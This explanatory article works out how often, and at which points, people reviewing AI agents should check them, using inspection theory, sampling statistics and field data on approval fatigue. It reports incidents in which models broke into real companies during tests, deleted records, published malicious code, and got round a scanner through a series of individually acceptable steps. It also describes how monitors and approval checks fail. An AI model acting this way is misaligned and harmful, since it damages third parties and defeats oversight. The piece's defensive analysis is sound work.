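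A transient fault can also have a persistent cause, which is easier to find. Anthropic's break-ins were transient, but they were possible only because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, knew about the misconfiguration until the July review. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating all internet access paths before the tests began would have helped to find the problem sooner. A reviewer could have checked the connections even when no test was running.

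### What logs can and cannot do

A complete log lets reviewers find faults that have already ended. With perfect reviews every 30 days, reviewers who read the log will find a two-day fault every time, on average about 15 days after it starts. Without the log, they would miss it in 14 cases out of 15.

A transient fault is still less certain to be found than a persistent one, which produces new evidence every month. Evidence of a transient fault appears in only one month's records, so reviewers who read only the records added since their last review see it once. With p = 0.5, half of these faults are never found. If the company keeps logs for 90 days and rereads all of them at each monthly review, reviewers have three chances to find each fault, and the share found rises to 87.5%, provided that the misses are independent.

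Rereading transcripts on a large scale has become feasible because AI models can do most of it. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to examine. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. This is good evidence about break-ins over the internet but provides little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, since the first scan excluded transcripts without signs of internet access.

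Even a crude record can be useful. *An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) considers inspectors who can read only a running total, such as the time a machine has spent under repair. If the total has grown since the last inspection, they know that at least one failure has occurred, but not how many. If it hasn't grown, there have been no failures. A count of outgoing connections from a sandbox that should have none would work the same way, and a reviewer could check it in seconds.

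Reviewers can also re-examine full transcripts with new methods. In July Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its researchers later restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw and checked whether they acted differently. They concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and Anthropic withdrew its earlier claims about what the model believed.

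None of this reverses the harm. During one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. A transcript may help the company work out what it lost, and the company can change any stolen passwords once it knows about them, but it can't make the data private again. Logs are also useful only if they cover the activity and nobody, including the model, has altered them. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in these incidents.

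### The cheapest interval

Reviewing more often shortens the delay but costs more. To find the best compromise, suppose that each review costs c, that faults begin at an average rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) per day, and that each fault costs L per day until someone finds it. Reviews then cost c/τ a day. If they never miss, each fault lasts τ/2 on average and costs Lτ/2, so faults cost λLτ/2 a day. The total daily cost is

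c/τ + λLτ/2

As τ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/τ² + λL/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

τ* = √(2c/(λL))

If a review costs $2,000, faults begin at a rate of 0.02 a day (one every 50 days), and each fault costs $500 a day, then τ* = √(4,000/10) = 20 days. At that interval, the company spends $100 a day on reviews and loses $100 a day to faults.

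If reviews can miss faults, τ(1/p − 1/2) replaces τ/2 as the expected delay, and the best interval becomes

τ* = √(c/(λL(1/p − 1/2)))

With p = 0.5, the best interval between reviews is about 11.5 days. The total cost rises from $200 to about $346 a day because the company pays for more reviews and also loses more to faults. In this example, a review that never missed a fault would be worth up to $6,000, three times the price of one that misses half the time. At that price, the company would hold a review about every 35 days. This is the financial argument for fewer, more thorough reviews, and it depends on the extra money actually raising p.

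The result is not very sensitive to bad estimates. Because of the square root, the best interval halves only when faults become four times as frequent or four times as costly. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by 25%, from $200 to $250 a day in the example with p = 1. A company that knows its fault rate only to within a factor of four can therefore still pick a reasonable interval.

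The rule goes back to Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, who set out the problem in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963). In their model a machine fails at a random time, but only an inspection can reveal it. Each inspection costs a fixed sum, takes no time and never misses, and the machine loses money at a constant rate from the failure until the inspection that finds it. They looked for the sequence of inspection dates with the lowest expected cost up to that point. If the failure rate is constant, the best dates are evenly spaced, and the interval satisfies

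e^(λτ) − λτ − 1 = λc/L

When λτ is small, the left side is close to (λτ)²/2, which gives the square-root rule. With the figures above, the exact solution is 18.8 days, compared with 20 from the rule.

If the failure rate changes as the machine ages, the intervals between inspections have to change too. According to *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, the exact schedule is then difficult to compute, because one has to repeat the calculation with a new first inspection date until the result is accurate enough. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) simplified the problem by assuming that inspections are frequent enough to describe as a number of checks per unit of time. He also gave a minimax solution, which minimizes the worst possible cost, for cases in which the probability of failure is unknown. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves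 the version in which tests take time and can miss a failure.

AI developers seldom have good figures for λ or L. They replace their models every few months and may not know about most of the faults, whereas a factory can count breakdowns over many similar machines. The square-root rule is still useful for routine faults that occur often enough to count, such as wrong answers from a customer-service agent, where an hour's delay does about as much harm on the first day as on the tenth. A later section covers schedules for fault rates that change.

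### Harm that nobody can undo

The rule fails when a single fault can do great and irreversible harm, because the loss then depends on whether a review takes place before the harm and no longer grows steadily with the delay. Maintenance engineers have studied the similar question of whether an inspection takes place before a breakdown. Sung (2012), in *Cost optimization of imperfect non-periodic inspections in a delay-time model*, uses the term "delay time" for the period in which a defect may develop into a failure. In *An asymptotical method to estimate the parameters of a deteriorating system* (2013), repair takes place at the first inspection after the damage begins or at the failure, whichever is earlier.

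Suppose irreversible harm follows w days after a fault begins, and w is shorter than τ. A review can prevent the harm only if it happens within those w days, so the chance of prevention is p × w/τ, the same as the chance of catching a transient fault of that length. If w is two days and the company reviews every 20 days, as the square-root rule recommended, even perfect reviewers (p = 1) will be too late nine times out of ten.

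The cost calculation also changes. Let the harm cost H, and let reviews be perfect. As long as τ is longer than w, the daily cost is

c/τ + λH(1 − w/τ) = λH + (c − λHw)/τ

Only the last term depends on the interval. If λHw is smaller than c, reviews cost more than they save, and on this calculation the company would do best to hold none. If λHw is larger than c, shortening the interval reduces the cost until τ equals w, when every review comes in time. An interval longer than w is therefore never cheaper than both holding no reviews and setting τ equal to w.

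For example, suppose a fault of this kind begins on average once in 5,000 days, or about 14 years, and causes $10 million of harm after two days. Without reviews, the expected loss is $2,000 a day. Reviews every 20 days, at $2,000 each, reduce the combined cost of harm and reviews by only 5%, to $1,900 a day, while reviews every two days reduce it to $1,000.

Longer and less regular warning times make periodic review more useful. If the time from fault to harm follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, perfect reviews every 30 days come too late in 37% of cases, reviews every ten days in 15%, and daily reviews in under 2%. A developer might have this much warning if a model's behaviour deteriorates gradually over a long training run.

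At the other extreme, a Python package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test was online for about an hour. It contained hidden malicious code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of that company's infrastructure. A daily review would have had at best about a 4% chance of falling within that hour. The automatic security systems of PyPI, the public package registry, removed the package without any human review at Anthropic. Preventing such harm requires a control that blocks the action before it takes effect. Anthropic reports that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, although known incidents are an easier test than new ones.

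For the most serious risks, the calculation needs a value for λ that nobody can estimate from experience, because even the first catastrophe would be unacceptable. The sum H may also be so large, or so hard to express in money, that small errors in λ change the result. A company can still estimate w by asking how quickly a fault could lead to irreversible harm. If that time is shorter than any interval at which people could realistically review the system, the company should not rely on periodic review for that risk.

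### Delays in 2026

Several incidents of 2026 have dates that can be set beside these formulas. All of them happened while developers were testing or training models.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer knew | Affected organisations told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, three test incidents | from April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
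| Anthropic, fourth test incident | January | August | by September | September |
| Google, three test incidents | May | late July at the latest | date not published | 18 September |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident 54 days after it happened, following a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Anthropic found its first three incidents between 85 and 114 days after the earliest of them, depending on the day in April, and the fourth after six to eight months. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying it notified the relevant developers in late July, but Google may have known earlier.

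None of these cases relied only on scheduled checkpoints, so we can't use the delays to test the formulas. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to go through its earlier training and test runs only after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Anthropic's search also followed that incident. The break-in prompted both unscheduled reviews, which is why the discoveries cluster in July and August. Without it, the delays would probably have been longer. A delay of 54 days could come from perfect reviews held every few months or from monthly reviews that missed the fault the first time. Published delays also leave out faults that nobody has found yet, so they probably make detection look faster than it is.

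The search itself accounted for little of Anthropic's delay. Staff began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents the next day. For most of the delay, nobody had a reason to look. Running the same search every 30 days would have found such incidents after about 15 days on average, and running it weekly would have found them after three or four. Either schedule would still have missed the fourth incident if each search left out the same transcripts. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

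A shorter review interval affects how soon a problem is discovered, but not how soon it is disclosed. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after finding the first incidents. The two that it managed to reach had not noticed anything. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 29 days after recording the Medicare incident internally, and attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they saw it almost 36 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a total of 84 days, counted from 18 June, the date of the access in American time.

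The public found out even later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September. OpenAI apologised five days after that, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Google confirmed its incidents when the Wall Street Journal reported them. It said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). An organisation that has not noticed a break-in can't start repairs until someone tells it. For Services Australia, the effective delay therefore lasted until it read the email, and OpenAI had known about the incident for more than a third of that time.

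## Review points within an agent's task

An agent can do many hours' worth of work in an afternoon, so monthly reviews cover only finished tasks. To catch a fault before the task ends, people have to place checkpoints inside it. They can set these by events in the task instead of by date, for example just before the agent deletes something. How often the agent should stop depends on where in a task failures tend to happen, and on whether reviewers still pay attention after dozens of requests.

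### Where an agent can stop

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that developers write checkpoints into an application's specification, alongside its agents, tools and data sources. Separate software would enforce the specification, so stopping at a checkpoint would not depend on the agent's own restraint.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. Someone could review the plan before the agent touches any records, when changing course takes almost no work. They could instead check the work every two hours, or require approval for a specific action, such as deleting the old database. Or they could wait until the agent or the software supervising it requests a review. The agent may do so if it finds two conflicting records for one customer, for example.

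Reviews at fixed times limit how much work the agent can build on a mistake, but they protect the old database only if one happens to fall just before the agent deletes it. If the agent deletes it at ten past three and the next review is at four, the reviewer can only confirm the loss. Requiring approval before the deletion always puts the review in time to prevent it. However, this does little about an error in the first hour that garbles the records, because the reviewer may not look at them until the agent asks to delete the originals. By then, there is most of a day's work to redo. A company that worries about both problems needs reviews at fixed times as well as approval before deletions.

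If an agent stops for approval only before irreversible actions, the stops can be rare enough for people to take them seriously. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, single uses of a tool such as running a command, by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that stopped only for those would stop about once in 125 calls. Claude made these judgments from limited context, and the sample overrepresents tasks with many calls, such as editing software. An agent that mostly sends emails to customers would have to stop far more often.

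Deciding in advance which actions need approval is harder. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is private but may be a leak if it is public. The automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore looks up the destination before allowing the action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even a good list of actions that need approval misses harm from a series of permitted steps.

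### A constant rate of failure

To choose the spacing of fixed points, a company needs some idea of when agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model based on METR's measure of task length, the 50% time horizon (h). If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the work, counted in human working time, it completes a task of length t with probability

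2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks under four hours, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

In the model, a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the task. This would fit agents that seldom recover from their own mistakes. Ord found that the model, which has one adjustable parameter, matched METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. It predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, would reach 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data.

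Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis that added a parameter k, making the probability of success 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and the estimate for every model was significantly below 1. With k = 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete an eight-hour task 58% of the time, compared with 63% under the constant rate (k = 1).

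*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that these curves cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, each with its own constant failure rate. Agents fail most of the long, hard tasks, so their successes on long tasks come mainly from easy ones. The combined curve then flattens as if the failure rate were falling, although it is constant in every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

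Running the same task twice can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, an agent should succeed on both runs of a four-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single run of an eight-hour task, because both require eight hours without a failure. Double successes should be rarer than single eight-hour successes if the rate falls during a task, and more common if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For all five leading models in METR's older data, double successes were common enough to suggest a rising rate.

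Two problems weaken that evidence. In METR's newer data, the result disappears for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks for which METR timed human workers. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, but METR never observed the same task at several lengths. Longer tasks may simply be disproportionately harder for agents.

The answer would affect where to put a review. For an eight-hour task and a 12-hour horizon, half of the failures occur in the first two hours if k = 0.6, which favours checking early. If k = 2, only 7% occur in the first two hours and 40% occur in the last two. A constant rate lies between these cases and is a reasonable starting assumption while the evidence is unsettled.

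### What the horizons measure

AI time horizons have grown quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is nearly five hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

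METR published a further update on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

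The horizon measures a task's difficulty in human working time. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person, so a checkpoint after "two hours" of work may come after half an hour by the clock. METR also warns that its human times are those of skilled people new to the project, and that its tasks are tidier than most real work. The tasks are mainly software, machine-learning and security problems that a program can score.

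The numbers are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can do. A company should use its own failure records if it has them.

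### An eight-hour task

An agent with a 12-hour horizon attempts an eight-hour task, with both durations measured in human working time. If a person reviews only the finished work, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−8/12), or 63%. If the reviewer finds every failure and the agent starts again from the beginning each time, it needs 1/0.63 = 1.59 attempts on average, or 12.7 hours of work.

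Now let the reviewer check the work every two hours. Each two-hour stage succeeds with probability 2^(−2/12), or 89%, and a failure costs only that stage. The expected work is 4 × 2/0.89, or about 9 hours. For a task of length t with n evenly spaced reviews, the general formula is

t × 2^(t/(nh))

Reviewers also miss failures. Suppose they catch 80% of them, and nobody catches the rest later. With one review at the end, 63% of attempts are sound, and another 7.4% (a fifth of the 37% that are flawed) pass despite their flaws. So 10.5% of accepted tasks (7.4/70.4) are flawed. With four reviews, 2.4% of accepted stages and 9.2% of completed tasks contain a flaw.

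The table extends the example to other numbers of reviews. The hours and the number of reviews held assume that reviewers find every failure, and the last column assumes that they find 80% of them.

| Planned reviews | Expected hours of work | Expected reviews held | Accepted tasks with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 1.6 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 9.2% |
| 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 9.0% |

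Under these assumptions, frequent review reduces rework far more than it reduces missed errors. Each failure has a one-in-five chance of getting past the reviewer, whether the review comes after two hours or eight. Missed errors fall slightly with frequent review, but only because the agent repeats less work and so has fewer chances to make new mistakes. Even with unlimited reviews, 8.8% of accepted tasks would be flawed. More accurate review helps much more, since a single review that caught 95% of failures would reduce the share to 2.9%.

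Whether the saved work is worth the extra reviews depends on how reviewers spend their time. If they read everything the agent produces, four reviews also save reading, because the agent produces 9 hours of work instead of 12.7. If each review takes an hour regardless of how much there is to read, four reviews take almost three more hours of a person's time to save 3.7 hours of an agent's, which is usually not worth it. The square-root rule for review intervals balances the same kind of fixed effort per review against losses from delay.

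### What would change the result

The least realistic assumption is probably that a missed flaw is never found later. A programmer who reviews the second stage of a project may well notice that the first stage is broken. If each later review had an independent 80% chance of finding every earlier flaw, and the agent could repair it cleanly, four reviews would leave about 3% of tasks flawed. Frequent review would then remove most of the missed errors as well as save work.

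The detection rate may also change with the number of reviews. Two hours of work are easier to check than eight. If this raised detection from 80% to 90%, the share of flawed tasks with four reviews would fall to 4.8%. But if repetition made reviewers careless and they caught only 60%, the share would rise to 17%. Below a detection rate of 77%, four reviews leave more flawed tasks than one review at 80%.

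The calculation also assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent always fails a task, retrying only wastes work, but an early review still lets a person take over or change the instructions after two hours instead of eight.

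The amount of work that extra reviews save depends on the agent's true horizon. If it were 5.2 hours, 2.3 times shorter than estimated, the expected work would be about 23 hours with a single review at the end and about 10 hours with four reviews. If it were 2.3 times longer than estimated, the figures would be 9.8 and 8.4 hours, and the extra reviews would hardly matter. Frequent checkpoints are most useful when an agent works near or beyond the limit of what it can do. This calculation excludes irreversible harm, which rework cannot repair.

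### How people oversee agents in practice

The most extensive field data come from Anthropic's study of interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, which used samples of about 500,000 for several of its measures. It found that users approve less and interrupt more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns, the stretches of work between the agent starting and next stopping.

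Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Other explanations are possible, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and the product asked for approval by default, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet. The common reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

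The agent also stopped on its own. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, and sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. These requests help the agent do what the user wants, but they can't replace required stops, because an agent that doesn't recognise an action as risky won't ask about it.

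People supervised complex work less closely. Among tool calls made by customers' agents, 87% had some form of human involvement on the simplest tasks, but only 67% did on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The median stretch of work lasted 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026.

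Later data suggest that approving every action gives little protection. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of plans. Some may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds about the task, not because of safety, but people do seem to read plans. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission requests.

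A high approval rate could also mean that most requests were harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session.

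Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in August 2026, and it chose the commands and the comparison. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they had no code of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their company's systems. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% fits what other researchers have found about approval fatigue, and it shows how far p can fall when a person has to make the same decision repeatedly.

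The classifier focuses on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This way, users see far fewer requests, and the requests come when something may be wrong. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

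### A pause at OpenAI

Checks on single actions, whether by people or by software, can miss the combined effect of a series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. This was the model that posted its results publicly against instructions. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to reach other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then got round the scanner through several steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself, and said openly that it was doing so.

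OpenAI's evaluations before deployment had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access to the model and used the incidents to build new tests. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and trained the model to retain them better. This is some evidence that losing track of instructions becomes more likely as a task goes on, whether or not the overall failure rate rises.

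The company also added a monitor that follows the whole session. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and prompts the user to review it. The user can resume the session after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

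That gives little reason for confidence, because OpenAI gave no detection rate and the replays resembled the incidents it had used to build the safeguards. The safeguards also covered only this deployment, not the testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt less. It has not said how many alerts are false alarms. If many are, users may learn to dismiss them and read them no more closely than permission requests.

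## What a review can show, once and repeatedly

Three quantities determine the probability p that a single review finds a fault: how common the fault is, how many outputs people read, and how often they recognise the fault when they see it. If a company keeps reviewing a system, it will also eventually get a false alarm by chance.

### How many outputs to read

Let a fault affect a share f of an agent's outputs, and let a reviewer who reads a faulty output recognise the fault with probability s. One output picked at random then leads to a discovery with probability f × s. The chance of finding nothing in n such outputs is (1 − fs)^n, so

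p = 1 − (1 − fs)^n

For a 95% chance of at least one discovery, (1 − fs)^n has to fall to 0.05. When fs is small, this takes about

n = 3/(fs)

outputs, since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the fault affects one output in a thousand and the reviewer never misses it, the company needs to read about 3,000 outputs. If the reviewer recognises it 60% of the time, it needs 5,000. At two minutes each, that is 167 hours of reading, or about a month of one person's work. A company that can read only 1,000 outputs has a 45% chance of finding this fault.

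The required sample size hardly depends on how much the agent produces, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Reviewers need a sample of 5,000 whether the agent produces 100,000 outputs a month or a million.

The outputs have to be independent of one another. If reviewers read 3,000 outputs from only 100 conversations, and the fault either spoils a whole conversation or doesn't occur in it, they have in effect looked at 100 cases. Even with s = 1, they can expect to find only faults that affect at least 3% of conversations.

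A company can estimate s by planting known faults among the outputs and measuring the share that reviewers find. A precise estimate requires many planted faults. If reviewers find 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. The sample needed to detect a one-in-a-thousand fault could then be anywhere from 3,700 to 8,300 outputs.

### What a clean result means

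If reviewers with s = 1 read 3,000 outputs and find nothing, the fault may still exist. A fault rate of one in a thousand or more would produce a clean review at most 5% of the time, but a rate of one in 2,000 would do so 22% of the time, and a rate of one in 10,000 would do so 74% of the time. With a million outputs a month, a rate of one in 10,000 means 100 faulty outputs. That may be tolerable if the fault is a clumsy answer to a customer, but not if it is a deleted database.

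The company also can't conclude from a clean sample alone that the fault rate has a 95% probability of being below one in a thousand, because that probability depends on what else the company knows. If the previous version of the agent had the fault and nobody has changed anything since, a clean sample is less reassuring than it would be for an agent with a good record.

Finding a fault once proves that it occurs but gives only a vague idea of how often. One occurrence in 3,000 outputs is compatible with any rate between about one in 540 and one in 120,000.

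All these figures apply only to the conditions from which the sample came. o3's increasingly frequent remarks about being under evaluation suggest that some models recognise tests. Their behaviour at a review may therefore not represent their behaviour between reviews. Reviewers can reduce this problem by sampling from logs of ordinary use. Reading more test transcripts does not solve it, because they come from the same tests.

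### Random, targeted and chronological samples

A random sample is the right way to find out how common a fault is, but it is an inefficient way to find rare faults, so reviewers often start with outputs that a monitor has flagged. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of outputs and these contain 80% of the faults. If one output in a thousand is faulty, 8% of the flagged outputs are, and a reviewer with s = 1 needs to read fewer than 40 of them for a 95% chance of finding a fault.

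However, this targeted sample doesn't show which faults the monitor missed. In the example, about one in 5,000 of the unflagged outputs is faulty, and finding one would take a random sample of about 15,000. A clean targeted review may therefore mean that the system works well or that the monitor flags the wrong things. To find out which, a company has to spend part of its reading time on unflagged outputs. The 80% figure can only come from a sample of unflagged outputs or from planted faults.

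Reading a session in chronological order helps reviewers detect harm that builds up over a series of acceptable steps. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) adds that an agent may store misleading content in its memory and treat it as established fact in later sessions. A random sample of single outputs would probably miss both. Chronological reading can also show when a change began. But it covers few sessions, and if reviewers always start with the first outputs after a release, they learn little about how the system behaves once users are used to it.

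### How well reviewers recognise faults

Under the formula, p depends on n × s, the number of outputs read multiplied by the chance of recognising a fault. Skimming 1,000 outputs with s = 0.2 gives the same p as reading 250 carefully with s = 0.8. Reading faster raises p only if s falls by a smaller factor than n rises.

People tend to trust a system that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots in flight simulators made errors in around 55% of cases where the automation was wrong, although they had the information to notice. If reviewers of AI outputs missed faults at that rate, s would be 0.45 and they would need almost 6,700 outputs to find a one-in-a-thousand fault. The comparison is rough because pilots deal with events in flight while reviewers read logs at a desk, but pilots are highly trained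 and have strong reasons to pay attention.

Asking the AI system to explain itself doesn't reliably help. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which users often accepted incorrect recommendations even when the system explained them. They recommend that people write down in their own words why they approve a high-stakes decision. This slows reviewers down, but makes it harder to approve a decision without thinking about it.

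Attention also declines with repetition. If s fell from 17% to 5% during a session, as the refusal rate did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the required sample would rise from about 18,000 outputs to 60,000. The testers were approving commands while doing other work, so a dedicated reviewer should do better. Still, a value of s measured in the first hour may not hold for the rest of the day.

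Reviewers' skill may decline over a longer period. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them and may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. It proposes regular practice without the AI system, as pilots have to fly without autopilot. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the effect, but the argument is plausible for any review that relies on professional judgment.

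### More work than reviewers can read

Code review gives the best evidence of what happens when output grows faster than the number of people who check it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from January 2024 to April 2026.

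By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The review itself also changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

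The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The shares in the table and the growth in volume together imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly constant, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. Developers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem with it, so the share of undone changes could also stay flat if reviewers became worse at finding faults.

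AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers were not simply approving them. The company-wide decline in human review is a trend at only one firm, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and was changing in other ways at the same time. The researchers could estimate AI's effect on output by comparing developers before and after they adopted it, but they had no such comparison for the amount of review.

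Public code shows a less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories of AI software from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so it may come from a few very active people. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automated work, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

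Some companies have given up on human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers cope with the extra volume of code, quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." More often, according to the study, the volume leads to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

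He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. The formula for p supports this advice. If a company picks a quarter of its low-risk changes at random and has people read them carefully, it can work out which faults it would probably find. If everyone skims whatever they have time for, the company can't work this out, because nobody knows n or s.

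### False alarms from repeated tests

In the cases discussed so far, finding a fault once has been enough. But for common faults, such as wrong answers, reviewers already know the fault occurs and want to know whether it has become more frequent. They compare the new rate with the old one and raise an alarm if the difference is too large to attribute to chance. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed.

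If the company repeats the test, it has more opportunities for a false alarm. University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a lecture on clinical trials, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed:

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Each test uses all data so far | Each test uses only new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
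| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
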